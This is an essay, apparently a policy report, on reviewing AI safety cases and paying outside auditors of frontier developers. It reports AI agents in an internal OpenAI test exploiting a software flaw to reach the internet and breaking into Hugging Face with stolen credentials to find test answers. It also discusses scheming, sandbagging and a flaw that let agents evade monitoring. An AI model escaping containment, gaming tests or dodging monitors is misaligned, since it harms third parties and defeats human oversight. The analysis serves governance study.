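The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI said the agents then used stolen credentials and other flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers in search of solutions to the test, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. Hugging Face said the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

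Limiting the number of users would not have prevented this, because the research model had no outside users. The test was in one respect more dangerous than a release, since OpenAI says the protections in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

Liability could apply here without a release, and the incident resembles the internal escape for which Ball thinks a developer should pay. But a victim has to know whom to sue. ITPro reported that people speculated for days about who was behind the attack before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have found it much harder to prove who was responsible.

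A regulator could also apply Koh and Sanguanmoo's kind of limit to internal tests, by restricting how many agents a developer can run together without safeguards and relaxing the limit only as evidence of secure containment builds up. There were reasons to tighten such a limit before the break-in. According to OpenAI's report, agents used the package software to communicate in unexpected ways in May, then compromised it and caused an outage in early July. A regulator could have acted on these events only if it had known about them, and current laws give officials little information about what happens inside developers. The limit would also have to allow some tests without safeguards, because a model's most dangerous abilities might otherwise go undiscovered until after its release.

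## Reviewing a written safety argument without repeating the work

Penalties and limits on release can work even if officials never follow a developer's reasoning. When officials do have to judge the reasoning, they can often find serious faults without running their own tests. To do so, they need the developer to explain how its evidence leads to its conclusion, which is the purpose of a safety case.

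### How a safety case fits together

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply them to decisions about both developing and releasing a model.

The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into sub-claims that should together establish it. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as a test result, and a reason why that evidence supports it. The developer also lists the assumptions the argument relies on but does not prove.

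Suppose a developer wants to sell a coding model to registered businesses for six months. It has built a filter to block requests for help with cyber attacks.

| Part of the safety case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The chance that a customer uses the model for an attack costing over $100 million is below 1 in 1,000 | The three sub-claims |
| Sub-claim | The filter refuses at least 99 percent of requests for help with an attack | Testers made 2,000 such requests and 8 got through |
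| Sub-claim | Staff close an account before it makes more than 20 such requests | Staff did so in every practice run |
| Sub-claim | An attack this large needs at least 5 useful answers from the model | Judgement of outside security experts |
| Assumption | No more than 500 customers will try | None |

If each request has a 1 percent chance of getting through, a hostile customer who makes 20 requests has about a 1.4 in a million chance of getting five or more answers. With 500 such customers, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 1,500, which is within the limit.

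### Checks that need no new tests

A reviewer who could not test the filter might still notice that this calculation treats the 20 requests as independent. But a customer who finds a wording that works can use it again. One success in the first 16 requests would then be enough, because it leaves at least four more in which to reuse the wording. The chance of that is about 15 percent, so roughly 74 of the 500 hostile customers would get all the help they needed. The sub-claims could therefore all be true without establishing the main claim.

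A long argument can also be less certain than any of its steps. If the main claim needs five sub-claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77 percent if they are independent, and could be as low as 75 percent if they are not. A developer can be very confident of every step and still barely reach an approval threshold of 75 percent.

The reviewer can also look for assumptions that the developer left out. The example works only if nobody opens several accounts, since a customer with ten accounts could make 200 requests. It also requires that nobody steals the model and runs it without the filter.

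A reviewer can check that the evidence concerns the system on sale mostly by comparing the description of the tested system with the description of the one being sold. If the testers used the March version and the developer plans to sell the June version, which can also run code and search the web, the 2,000 test requests are weak evidence of what customers will be able to do.

Safety engineers use the word *defeater* for a doubt that, if justified, would undermine a claim or break the link between the claim and its evidence. A reviewer can ask the developer to list the defeaters it knows of and answer each one. In the example, the reusable wording is a defeater, and a developer who had not thought of it probably did not search carefully.

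The regulator can later score some of the developer's predictions, such as how many requests will get past the filter in the first three months. Suppose the developer makes ten predictions with 95 percent confidence in each, and seven come true. If that confidence had been justified and the predictions were independent, the developer would have had only about a 1 percent chance of getting seven or fewer right. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. This developer scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

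If a developer's predictions score badly, the regulator has a reason to discount its next safety case, even if the regulator can't follow the technical details. But a developer can get a good score by choosing easy predictions, so the regulator should choose some of the questions. Scores also provide little information about disasters that neither side expects to see even once in a decade.

### What these checks leave open

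An argument can pass all of these checks and still rest on false evidence. A reviewer cannot tell from the file whether 80 requests got through instead of the reported 8, or whether the developer left out a test that went badly. The reviewer may also miss a danger that the developer missed. In many industries that use safety cases, the main worry is parts that fail by accident, but a hostile user or a misaligned model will look for whatever the argument covers least well.

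A regulator also learns little from a document about how carefully a company works. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier-model launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary as it sprinted from launch to launch. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A regulator who had read all 12 reports probably could not have told who was right.

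The checks also become less informative as developers learn to pass them. Suppose that, in the earlier pool of 70 sound and 30 unsound submissions, 90 percent of the sound ones and 60 percent of the unsound ones pass. Approving those that pass lets through 63 sound and 18 unsound submissions, for a total benefit of 9. If developers with unsound systems then learn to write tidier arguments and pass 90 percent of the time, the same rule produces a total loss of 18. A regulator should expect this, because an AI model can tidy up an argument with very little effort. A failed check remains informative because it identifies a specific problem that the developer has to answer.

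### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case on *scheming* for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

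*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of a review by six outside reviewers. Its authors list affiliations with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. The reviewers had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person.

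The reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing each other. They then checked the logic step by step, worked out how the model could cause harm, read the literature DeepMind cited, and wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

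Several of the gaps the reviewers found concerned basic definitions. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They did not know whether the "model" included the tools and software around it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run services with billions of users.

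The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but most of the text addressed only harm through scheming.

Other gaps were in the reasoning. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. A faulty software update that nobody had tried to hide crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's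 loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, but a model trying to cause harm could presumably exploit the same weak controls.

The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was trying its best. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*, matters especially for an either-or argument. If each half of DeepMind's second claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, there is only a 1 percent chance that both are wrong. But sandbagging would distort both sets of tests, which could raise that chance to as much as 10 percent.

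The reviewers also praised DeepMind's tests as thoughtful and its safety case as unusually open about its structure and possible defeaters. However, DeepMind did not estimate the risk from the defeaters it listed or explain why that risk was acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers start by asking what decision a safety case is meant to support and getting a description of the system, its users and how it will be overseen. The developer should state when the case expires and what would make it expire sooner. Reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's analysis. If the developer has to keep some evidence confidential, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the case and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Developers should also publish as much as they can.

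Many of these problems were visible on the first reading, especially to the more experienced reviewers, so the quickest checks seem to have been among the most productive. Barrett and colleagues write that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Two team members found a formal method of weighing the evidence useful as an exercise, but its results were not directly useful.

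The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and judged what may have been a research paper by the standards of a deployment decision. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They also describe the gaps as typical of the field. A regulator who applied the same standard to every developer would therefore probably reject nearly every submission, and could not use the standard to tell sound submissions from unsound ones until some developers learned to meet it.

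Time is a more immediate problem than cost. If officials face twenty releases a year and spend four person-months on each, they need about seven full-time reviewers for one round of comments on one kind of risk. An agency could afford several times that many. But the DeepMind review took three months, and DeepMind had expected its conclusion to cover only the model's immediate successors within four months. A regulator working at the same pace would finish after most of that period had passed.

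### Whether judging a plan is easier than producing one

Reviewing a safety case makes sense only if someone can judge an argument they could not have produced. AI researchers have debated whether people can do this mainly when discussing *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system that helps researchers find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. People would then have to recognise which of the system's ideas were good.

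In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claimed that evaluation is easier than generation for academic research, including alignment research. In peer review, for example, a referee can read in a few hours a paper that took months to write. Leike also gave counterexamples. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

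The most important reply for regulators is that an author can aim to convince rather than to be right. One response to *A minimal viable product for alignment* on the forum LessWrong points out that selecting plans that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for plans that fool the reviewer. Suppose 1,000 plans would convince a reviewer, but only 10 of them are sound. An author who looks only for a convincing plan will usually submit one of the 990 flawed ones. An honest author looking for a sound plan will do much better, but the reviewer may not be able to tell the two authors apart.

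How bad this is depends on the reviewer. If more time or outside critics let the reviewer find the flaw in 99 percent of the unsound plans, about 10 of those remain alongside the 10 sound ones, and a convincing plan has an even chance of being sound. But an author can also try more drafts. If each unsound draft has a 5 percent chance of fooling the reviewer, and the author writes 20 independent drafts, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one would fool the reviewer. A developer with a good imitation of the reviewer, perhaps an AI model trained on past decisions, could find that draft before submitting anything.

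John Wentworth objects on different grounds in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). He argues that people usually get poor results when they pay for intellectual work they could not have done themselves. In the comments, Jonathan Paulson replied that this proves too much, because companies outsource such work all the time. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone, and the head of Boeing could not design a modern plane.

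Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually works for other reasons. The buyer could have done the work, or is buying a standard product, or mainly wants to keep up appearances. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work. He expects mediocre results to be more common than complete failure. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app to track customers and got a slow, buggy one. He could see the app was bad once he had it, but he would have needed to know how to code to pick a competent developer.

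Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, argued that a buyer without expertise can succeed when the result is easy to check. Building Apollo 11 was hard, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine however much he offered, because nobody at the time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Wentworth broadly agreed, and added that people can verify more as they understand a subject better.

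A regulator is in a worse position than the uncle, because it has to decide before release and cannot easily return a model that has caused a disaster. One remedy, based on Wentworth's point about doctors, is to have competing experts criticise each safety case. This will work better for claims about known attacks on known safeguards than for claims about how future systems will behave.

*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes a similar distinction. Carlsmith thinks people have a decent record of evaluating work in biology, physics and computer science, where experiments correct their mistakes, and a weaker one in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future. He thinks much of alignment research resembles the first group, which gives some support to Leike. A safety case usually contains both kinds of claim. Researchers can test whether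 a filter stops known attacks, but a claim that severe harm would require exceptional stealth depends much more on judgement.

There is little direct evidence on how well this kind of review works. The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can find important faults in a safety argument without repeating its tests, but nobody knows how many faults they missed, and DeepMind had listed some of the weaknesses itself. The Boeing 737 MAX certification shows how badly review can fail when reviewers never receive key information. Reviewers may also approve an argument to hide that they don't understand it, even if an expert could easily judge it.

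AI systems could help people find flaws, but early experience is mixed. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

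Much of the disagreement comes from treating rejection and approval as the same task. A reviewer can reject an argument after finding one serious flaw, which can take far less knowledge than the author has. To approve it, the reviewer must be confident that no serious flaw remains, which may take as much knowledge as writing the argument did. Written review is therefore much better at catching bad arguments than at confirming good ones.

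### Safety cases for training runs

Most safety cases concern a finished model, but the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

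OpenAI's guidelines cover model behaviour, containment and monitoring. They recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and pause a run automatically if a serious alert goes unanswered. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) noted.

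Under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), adds that the managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously. But all these managers work for the company that wants the run to go ahead, so a regulator would learn little from their approval unless it could see the safety case and any objections.

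In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger thezvi called the guidelines a good aspirational list and thought that following them fully would be a great improvement, but doubted that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system and worried about relying on a list of risks. thezvi also suggested that developers count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards stop it. This would help regulators, because attempts are more common than successful escapes and would reveal problems sooner.

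OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, while it was still working on a framework to put them into practice. Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A flaw that let agents avoid monitoring would defeat any safety case that relied on it, and a reviewer with only the document could not have found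 the flaw.

OpenAI said by November that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thezvi reports that OpenAI has also engaged four outside groups to complement its safety cases. Mother Jones, however, criticised the limits on their access.

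Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross a set level of capability. For the first level, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They left open how anyone would enforce the levels and what part governments might play.

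The levels at which a safety case is due would be defined partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator using the same measure would depend on the developer's figures to know when a safety case was due.

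## Paying outside auditors to check

An auditor with access to a developer's systems can rerun the tests, read the logs and interview the staff, and so can find faults that no one could find by reading the safety case alone. But the regulator still has to decide how much to trust the certificate the auditor issues.

The earlier pool has 70 sound and 30 unsound submissions. Approving a sound one gains 1, and approving an unsound one loses 3. A strict auditor certifies 90 percent of the sound submissions and 20 percent of the unsound ones. If the regulator approves whatever this auditor certifies, it approves 63 sound submissions and 6 unsound ones, for a total of 45. A lenient auditor certifies every sound submission and 80 percent of the unsound ones. Approving whatever this auditor certifies gives a total of −2, which is worse than the 0 from refusing everything.

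If the regulator can't tell the two auditors apart but randomly sends half of the submissions to each, the total is 21.5, so the certificates are still useful. If developers choose their auditor, those with unsound systems go to the lenient one. Those with sound systems do too, because the lenient auditor never rejects them by mistake. The total then falls to −2.

Delegation therefore helps only if the regulator can judge auditors better than it can judge submissions, or can stop developers from choosing the auditor they prefer. Hadfield and Clark (2026) suggest in *Regulatory Markets* that judging auditors may be easier, partly because a government might have to watch five or ten of them instead of 1,000 AI companies. But there are only about five frontier AI developers, so using auditors would not reduce the number of firms the regulator has to watch.

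### Who chooses, pays and dismisses

Government staff can do the checking themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it tested Fable 5's safeguards. A developer can't fire these evaluators, but it can decline to take part if the scheme is voluntary.

More often, the developer hires the auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers who share non-public information with outside assessors typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish, and it can hire someone else next time.

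Hadfield and Clark propose a *regulatory market*, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator can demand data, impose technical requirements and collect fines. If it doesn't achieve the outcomes, the government can suspend or revoke its licence.

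This works best when the outcome is easy to measure, such as the accident rate of self-driving cars. It would be much harder in Hadfield and Clark's main example for frontier AI, in which a government licenses *red teams*, testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to check that the model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. An expert group would license a red team if its work "warrants high confidence" that the model is not vulnerable, and the group would decide what counts as high confidence. Nobody can compare red teams by counting biological attacks, so the experts would have to judge their methods, which takes much the same knowledge as judging a developer's safety case.

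Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme that rewards developers for joining. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would set safety standards and audit its members once a year. Certified developers could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misuse their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball suggests that legislators could also limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage.

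The reward may appeal most to risky developers. If certification costs $50 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $10 million a year in damages for misuse has little reason to join, while one that expects to pay $200 million would save $150 million. The scheme would then rely on the private bodies to turn away risky developers or make them safer. Ball expects certification to also help developers win corporate customers, which would give safer ones a reason to join.

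*Embedded evaluators* work inside a laboratory for a long period. They can see systems that never reach the market, and most current laws cover such systems poorly. But if the company takes part voluntarily, it decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Government | Taxpayers, perhaps with industry fees | Whatever the law or a voluntary agreement allows | Government |
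| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Whatever the contract allows | Developer |
| Regulatory market | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Whatever the private regulator requires | Developer can switch; government can revoke the licence |
| Private governance with liability protection | Developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | A yearly audit against the private body's standards | Developer can leave; government can revoke the licence |
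| Embedded evaluators, under a voluntary pledge | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Continuing access, within limits the developer accepts | Developer |

### Why rewards for catching violations fail

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model of a regulatory market to argue that paying auditors for each violation they find would fail to make them work hard.

In the model, two companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If both are careful, each can expect a payoff of 49, which is half of a prize worth 100, minus 1 for safety work. A careless company racing a careful one always finishes first and can expect 60. If both are careless, each can expect 30. Each company is therefore tempted to skip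 safety work, although both would be better off if neither did.

If an auditor catches a careless company 60 percent of the time and slows it to half the speed of its careful rival, a caught company still has a one-in-three chance of winning. Cutting corners against a careful rival is then worth 44, with 24 coming from the cases where the company escapes and 20 from those where it is caught. Being careful is worth 49, so the auditor deters the company. With these numbers, any detection rate above about 41 percent would be enough.

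A thorough auditor has to pay for skilled staff and good tools. Suppose it spends $1 million more per client than a lazy auditor, who never catches anyone. A flat payment to every auditor would not help, because the lazy one would still earn $1 million more. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. Under a *bounty*, the government pays an auditor only for catching a careless company. Under what they call a *vigilant incentive*, it pays every auditor but takes the money back from one that lets a careless company through. With a payment of $1.2 million, the model gives these profits:

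| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, lazy auditor | Vigilant incentive, thorough auditor | Vigilant incentive, lazy auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −$1.00 million | $0 | $0.20 million | $1.20 million |
| Always careless | −$0.28 million | $0 | −$0.57 million | $0 |
| Careful only if the auditor is thorough | −$1.00 million | $0 | $0.20 million | $0 |

The last row matters most, because companies in the model can see how thorough their auditor is before they decide how careful to be. A thorough auditor makes them comply, so it finds no violations and collects no bounties. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a $2 million bounty, a thorough auditor would profit by $0.20 million if companies were always careless, but it would still lose $1 million once they responded by complying. The auditor therefore does better by being lazy, and companies go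 back to cutting corners.

The vigilant incentive pays the auditor for deterring violations. If companies are careful only when the auditor is thorough, the thorough auditor keeps its payment and the lazy one loses it. When the lazy auditor catches nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is $1 million here.

Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy whichever of their peers are doing best. Under bounties, auditors stop investing and companies behave as if there were no auditors. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors invest. If companies become careful out of habit, a lazy auditor earns $1.20 million and a thorough one $0.20 million, so some auditors become lazy and some companies become careless again.

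The government can also pay too much. In the model, an auditor whose two clients are both careless keeps its payment only if it catches both, which a thorough auditor does 36 percent of the time. If the payment is above about $2.8 million, it is worthwhile for an auditor to be thorough even when this deters nobody. Auditors then slow down companies when taking the risk would have been better for society, which the researchers call overregulation. But the basic model counts only the companies' own payoffs as society's interest. If, for example, the researchers add harm to outsiders equal to a fifth of the benefits of getting the technology early, overregulation matters much less and larger payments become worthwhile.

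The paper also finds that a regulatory market handles uncertainty better than direct government regulation. In this comparison, the government catches as many violations as the thorough auditors do and deters more companies when the risk is high, but it does worse overall because it always inspects at full strength, even when the risk is low. A real agency could inspect less when it learned that a technology was fairly safe, so the government's worse result is due more to its inflexibility than to its being a public regulator.

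Bounties might also lead auditors to invent or exaggerate violations, especially if most companies are careful, and would give companies more reason to treat auditors as enemies. Bova and colleagues warn that a rating system could have the same effect as a bounty if it credited auditors mainly for reporting violations.

### What the government has to observe

The vigilant incentive depends on the government finding out when an auditor has missed a violation, which it always does in the model. If the government discovered only one in four missed violations, the payment would have to exceed $4 million instead of $1 million, because a lazy auditor would usually keep the money. If it discovered none, no payment would be large enough.

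The government could save money by threatening auditors with a larger loss. Suppose it re-examines one audit in ten and always finds what a lazy auditor missed. A payment of $1.2 million is then enough if the auditor would also lose its licence and the licence is worth at least $8.8 million in future profits. For frontier AI, with perhaps twenty releases a year, officials would re-examine two audits in depth each year. That is more manageable than assessing every submission before release, and officials can take longer because the developer isn't waiting for their decision.

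The government also has to decide whether the auditor should have caught the violation. Even a thorough auditor in the model misses 40 percent of careless companies. If officials punished every miss, good auditors might stay out of the market. Bova and colleagues note that few firms would want a business that one missed fault could destroy. But lazy auditors would keep their payments if officials excused every miss that an auditor called unavoidable. To tell good auditors from lazy ones, officials need to know what a competent auditor could have found. If a claim has no reliable test, no auditor can be at fault for missing the problem, and the incentive to check carefully disappears.

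Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that understands the newest AI systems and can monitor developers independently. They see private auditors as a complement to that capacity, and admit that nobody knows in advance what detection rate a market of auditors would achieve. Their model also assumes that companies learn by copying their peers, which fits 50 companies better than five, since a few large companies are more likely to plan ahead.

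### What an audit can establish today

A certificate is more useful if it states how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. They define an audit as using non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
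|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Yes, this was the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
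| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers. But no audit available in January 2026 could rule out serious deception by the company, which limits how far a regulator can rely on a certificate. If more than one certified developer in a hundred has hidden a disqualifying fault, a certificate cannot meet an approval threshold of 99 percent, however good the auditor's tests are.

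Audits at higher levels need more access. Depending on the audit's scope, the auditor may need to interview staff and study the model's internal workings, how the company trained it and allocates computing power, and records of how managers made safety decisions. Some of this information could help competitors or attackers if it leaked. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that the company cannot share directly, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

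Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can cause harm without reaching customers. An audit limited to the released version of a model would not have covered the internal test from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Audits also go out of date quickly, so they propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Slow-moving matters such as company governance would get periodic reviews, a new release or serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor whatever changes daily.

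The paper proposes keeping auditors honest with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Somebody would have to judge this body too, but it would see the work of many auditors and could compare how they handled similar claims.

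More than 40 people contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Some worked for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. That makes the paper's judgement that the two highest levels were not yet feasible more convincing, because it limits what auditors can promise to sell.

### When governments do their own auditing

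Other dangerous industries have already had to divide this work between officials and private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine auditing regimes, most of them American. They include the regimes for passenger aircraft, medical software, radio equipment, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants.

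Public bodies tended to do more of the work when

- the possible harm to outsiders was large,
- the risks were poorly understood,
- it was expensive to verify that a company had followed the rules, and
- the auditor had to handle sensitive information.

Nuclear cybersecurity scores high on potential harm and sensitivity, and public officials judge the evidence themselves. Radio equipment is much less dangerous and comes in far more varieties than an agency could test, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials oversee the auditors. Public bodies were also more involved in industries with a few large companies, where there are fewer audits to do.

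Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for AI. A government should first assess how critical an audit is on those four counts. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, should do the critical audits. For the others, the government can ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work most efficiently, which will often be a private firm.

The researchers recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for critical risks that require access to a model's inner workings, such as some tests of whether it could help with a biological attack. Private auditors, overseen by officials, could check a company's governance and security and run tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs. The researchers roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this. Recruiting that many would be hard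 because most of the experts work for AI companies, but there are few frontier AI developers, which would limit the number of audits.

The study shows how governments have divided the work, which may not be how they should. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective the nine regimes were. They assume a regime works better when the type of auditor suits the risks, and they use rough indicators for some of those risks. For example, they measure uncertainty partly by the share of an industry's technical standards still under development. With only nine cases, history and politics could also explain much of the pattern.

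A public body can be formally in charge of an audit without knowing enough to judge it. In a broad comparison, Stein and colleagues describe public bodies as heavily involved at all three stages of aviation audits, but this hides the fact that the FAA had left most of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

### Will developers pick the lenient auditor?

The best argument for competition among auditors is that it could lead to better tests. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments are bad at inventing them because they rarely take financial risks on new technology, and that AI companies invest in safety tools mainly to meet their own goals. A market of private regulators could attract investors and give engineers at AI companies a reason to leave and build testing tools. Competing auditors might also expose each other's failures.

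In their design, auditors are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because every auditor must meet the government's standard to keep its licence. This works only if the government can enforce the standard. Otherwise, the cheapest auditor may be the one that checks least thoroughly. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably.

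Under the leading proposals, the developer would typically select and pay its own certifier, which AI Frontiers calls their key design flaw. It would prefer compulsory insurance. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They give the example of credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were shielded by law from liability for their errors. They conclude that regulatory markets work only if governments are willing to pay for oversight of the private regulators.

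The small number of frontier developers makes the conflict of interest worse. An auditor with 50 equal clients loses 2 percent of its revenue if one leaves, but an auditor with two equal clients loses half. Hadfield and Clark say competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. They suggest that auditors could operate worldwide, with each country licensing those that meet its own goals. Auditors would then not need to build a separate business in every country, but there would still be only a few frontier developers to hire them.

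**Punishing all of an auditor's clients.** Ball would deter lenient auditing by making developers share the consequences. If a private auditor negligently certifies a developer whose model then causes serious harm, the government could revoke the auditor's licence, and all its other clients would lose their liability protection too. Suppose a lenient auditor saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $400 million. The developer should avoid that auditor if choosing it raises the yearly chance of losing protection by more than 5 percentage points.

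The threat is weaker when many developers choose the same body. If four of the five frontier developers used one body, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate to do it. Choosing the most popular body could then be safest for a developer, which is the opposite of what Ball intends. The threat is also weaker if developers can quickly get certified elsewhere.

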